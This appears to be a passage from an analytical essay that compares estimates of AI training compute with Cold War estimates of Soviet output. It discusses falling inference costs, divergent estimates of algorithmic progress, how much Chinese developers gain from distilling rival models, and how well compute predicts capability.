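Analysts who misjudged the 1981 harvest waited until 1986 for the official figure, and those who misjudged the gold reserve until 1991. Analysts of AI compute learn of their errors much sooner. Amazon revealed how many Trainium2 chips it had deployed a month after Epoch AI's estimate, and SpaceX's prospectus appeared eight months after the satellite image of Colossus 2's chillers. Epoch AI also publishes its methods and corrections, whereas most CIA reports were classified, so few people could point out mistakes in them.

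AI compute changes much faster than the Soviet harvest did, which reduces the advantage. The 1986 harvest was about a third larger than the 1981 harvest, while OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year. An error that takes a year to emerge therefore applies to a time when OpenAI had about a quarter of its present compute and an older mix of chips.

Moscow eventually published an official figure for the harvest, which analysts had been estimating, even if that figure was inflated. AI companies' filings give dollars, megawatts and sometimes chips, but not the number people most want to know, the FLOP used to train a flagship model. Epoch AI's two estimates for GPT-4.5 differ threefold, and unless OpenAI publishes the figure or has to reveal it in court, outsiders may never learn which is closer.

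A handful of successful checks can't show that the published ranges are wide enough, either. If an organization's 90% intervals contain the true value only 70% of the time, the chance that four independent checks all succeed is still 0.7⁴, or about 24%.

On this premise, AI is easier than the Soviet case for chips and spending, and harder for individual training runs.

### Does compute answer the question?

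Volin and Walters assumed 190 kilograms of wheat and rye per person per year, at which rate a ton feeds about five people. The Soviet shift toward meat changed how much grain the country needed, but a ton of bread grain fed as many people in 1985 as in 1955.

People who ask about training compute often want to know what a model can do, or how soon someone else could build one like it. The compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. The cost of using a model with that ability is also falling, but this is a separate trend, and estimates of it are easier to find because prices are public.

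*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. The decline was fastest just after a model first reached a score, at 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

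The result depends heavily on what one counts. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed about 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that prices adjusted for quality only about halved each year. The cost of a completed task stopped falling, because newer models generate more text while they reason. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the estimated annual price decline by two-thirds. Roodman and Bye's result probably differs partly because they looked for the cheapest model that could reach a given score, which is not what most customers buy.

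None of these figures measures training compute. Prices also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept smaller profits. A company can spend heavily on training a large model and then use it to train a small one that is cheap to run.

### How fast training needs fall

Estimates for training itself vary even more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three close estimates from earlier work by Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of the cost of running models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a faster rate that includes post-training, with an 80 percent interval of 2- to 50-fold a year.

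The highest estimate is in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each level of ability, it tracks the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them, so it measures how quickly followers can catch up rather than how quickly the leaders improve. The last column of the table shows, for each rate, how much training compute a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would need in two years.

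| Estimate | Yearly fall in training compute for a given ability | Needed after two years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier | 2.8-fold | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Amodei | 4-fold | 6 × 10^24 |
| Epoch AI, including post-training | 10-fold | 10^24 |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 3 × 10^22 |

The figures in the last column differ by a factor of about 450. Even someone who knew a model's training compute exactly could not confidently estimate how much a rival would need two years later.

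Secrecy causes some of this disagreement. To measure how fast training needs fall, analysts must know how much compute each model took, and for many leading models they don't. If they put a new model's compute at half the true figure, they will credit the missing half to better methods. MIRI's estimate uses Epoch AI's compute figures, so errors in those figures affect it too.

There may be no single rate to find, because some methods help more at larger scale. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) notes that such methods can even be harmful at small scale. A developer with little compute therefore can't count on the same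 savings from a method as a developer with a lot.

### How much does distillation explain?

*Distillation* means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, which lets a developer benefit from compute that someone else paid for. In one early case, a distilled model kept 97 percent of the original's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute. An analyst counting the developer's chips would not see this benefit.

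Sources disagree about how much Chinese developers owe to distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters found that the practice was widespread. In one case, researchers in Shanghai took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 Chinese and English examples for training one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

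In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut a developer's compute needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, so on this view distillation narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Distillation needs little data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distill DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

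Distillation also transfers some skills better than others. The smallest Qwen model trained on R1's outputs scored 84 percent on the mathematics benchmark MATH, compared with 97 percent for R1. On harder problems from the AIME competition, it scored 29 percent, compared with 80 percent for R1. An analyst who looked only at the MATH scores would greatly overestimate how much of R1's ability the small model had acquired.

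The official and the two insiders could all be right. Suppose a Chinese developer matches a rival that has ten times its compute, and distillation cuts the compute it needs by a factor of four. Other causes must then account for the remaining factor of 2.5. Distillation would be the largest single cause, but the developer would not have matched its rival without the others.

Developers that arrive later also need less compute. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. If training needs fall tenfold a year, a developer seven months behind needs about a quarter of the leader's compute. This reduction partly overlaps with the one from distillation, because better training data, including text written by other models, is part of why training needs fall.

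### What compute can still predict

Compute is more informative for comparing rivals at the same moment, since they can all use many of the same new methods. Epoch AI considers it the biggest factor determining which companies can compete at the frontier. Every model that has led Epoch AI's capabilities index since 2023 came from the United States, whose companies also own most of the world's AI compute. But ranking models by training compute gives only an approximate order of capability. Epoch AI thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, so this ranking would have placed them too high.

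Forecasts of when a rival will catch up are less reliable. In May 2026, Amodei said that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese developer Moonshot released a model that rivaled leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). This doesn't prove Amodei wrong, because general benchmarks don't measure hacking, and even an exact count of Moonshot's chips would not have shown whether he was right.

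This premise is where AI is most clearly harder to estimate than Soviet output. If the computing needed to match a given model falls tenfold each year, a developer at the end of 2028 could match a model that took 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2026 with only 10^25, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. A hundred H100s at 30 percent utilization would need about 11 years for this, but 10,000 would need about six weeks and would fit in a data center of about 15 megawatts.
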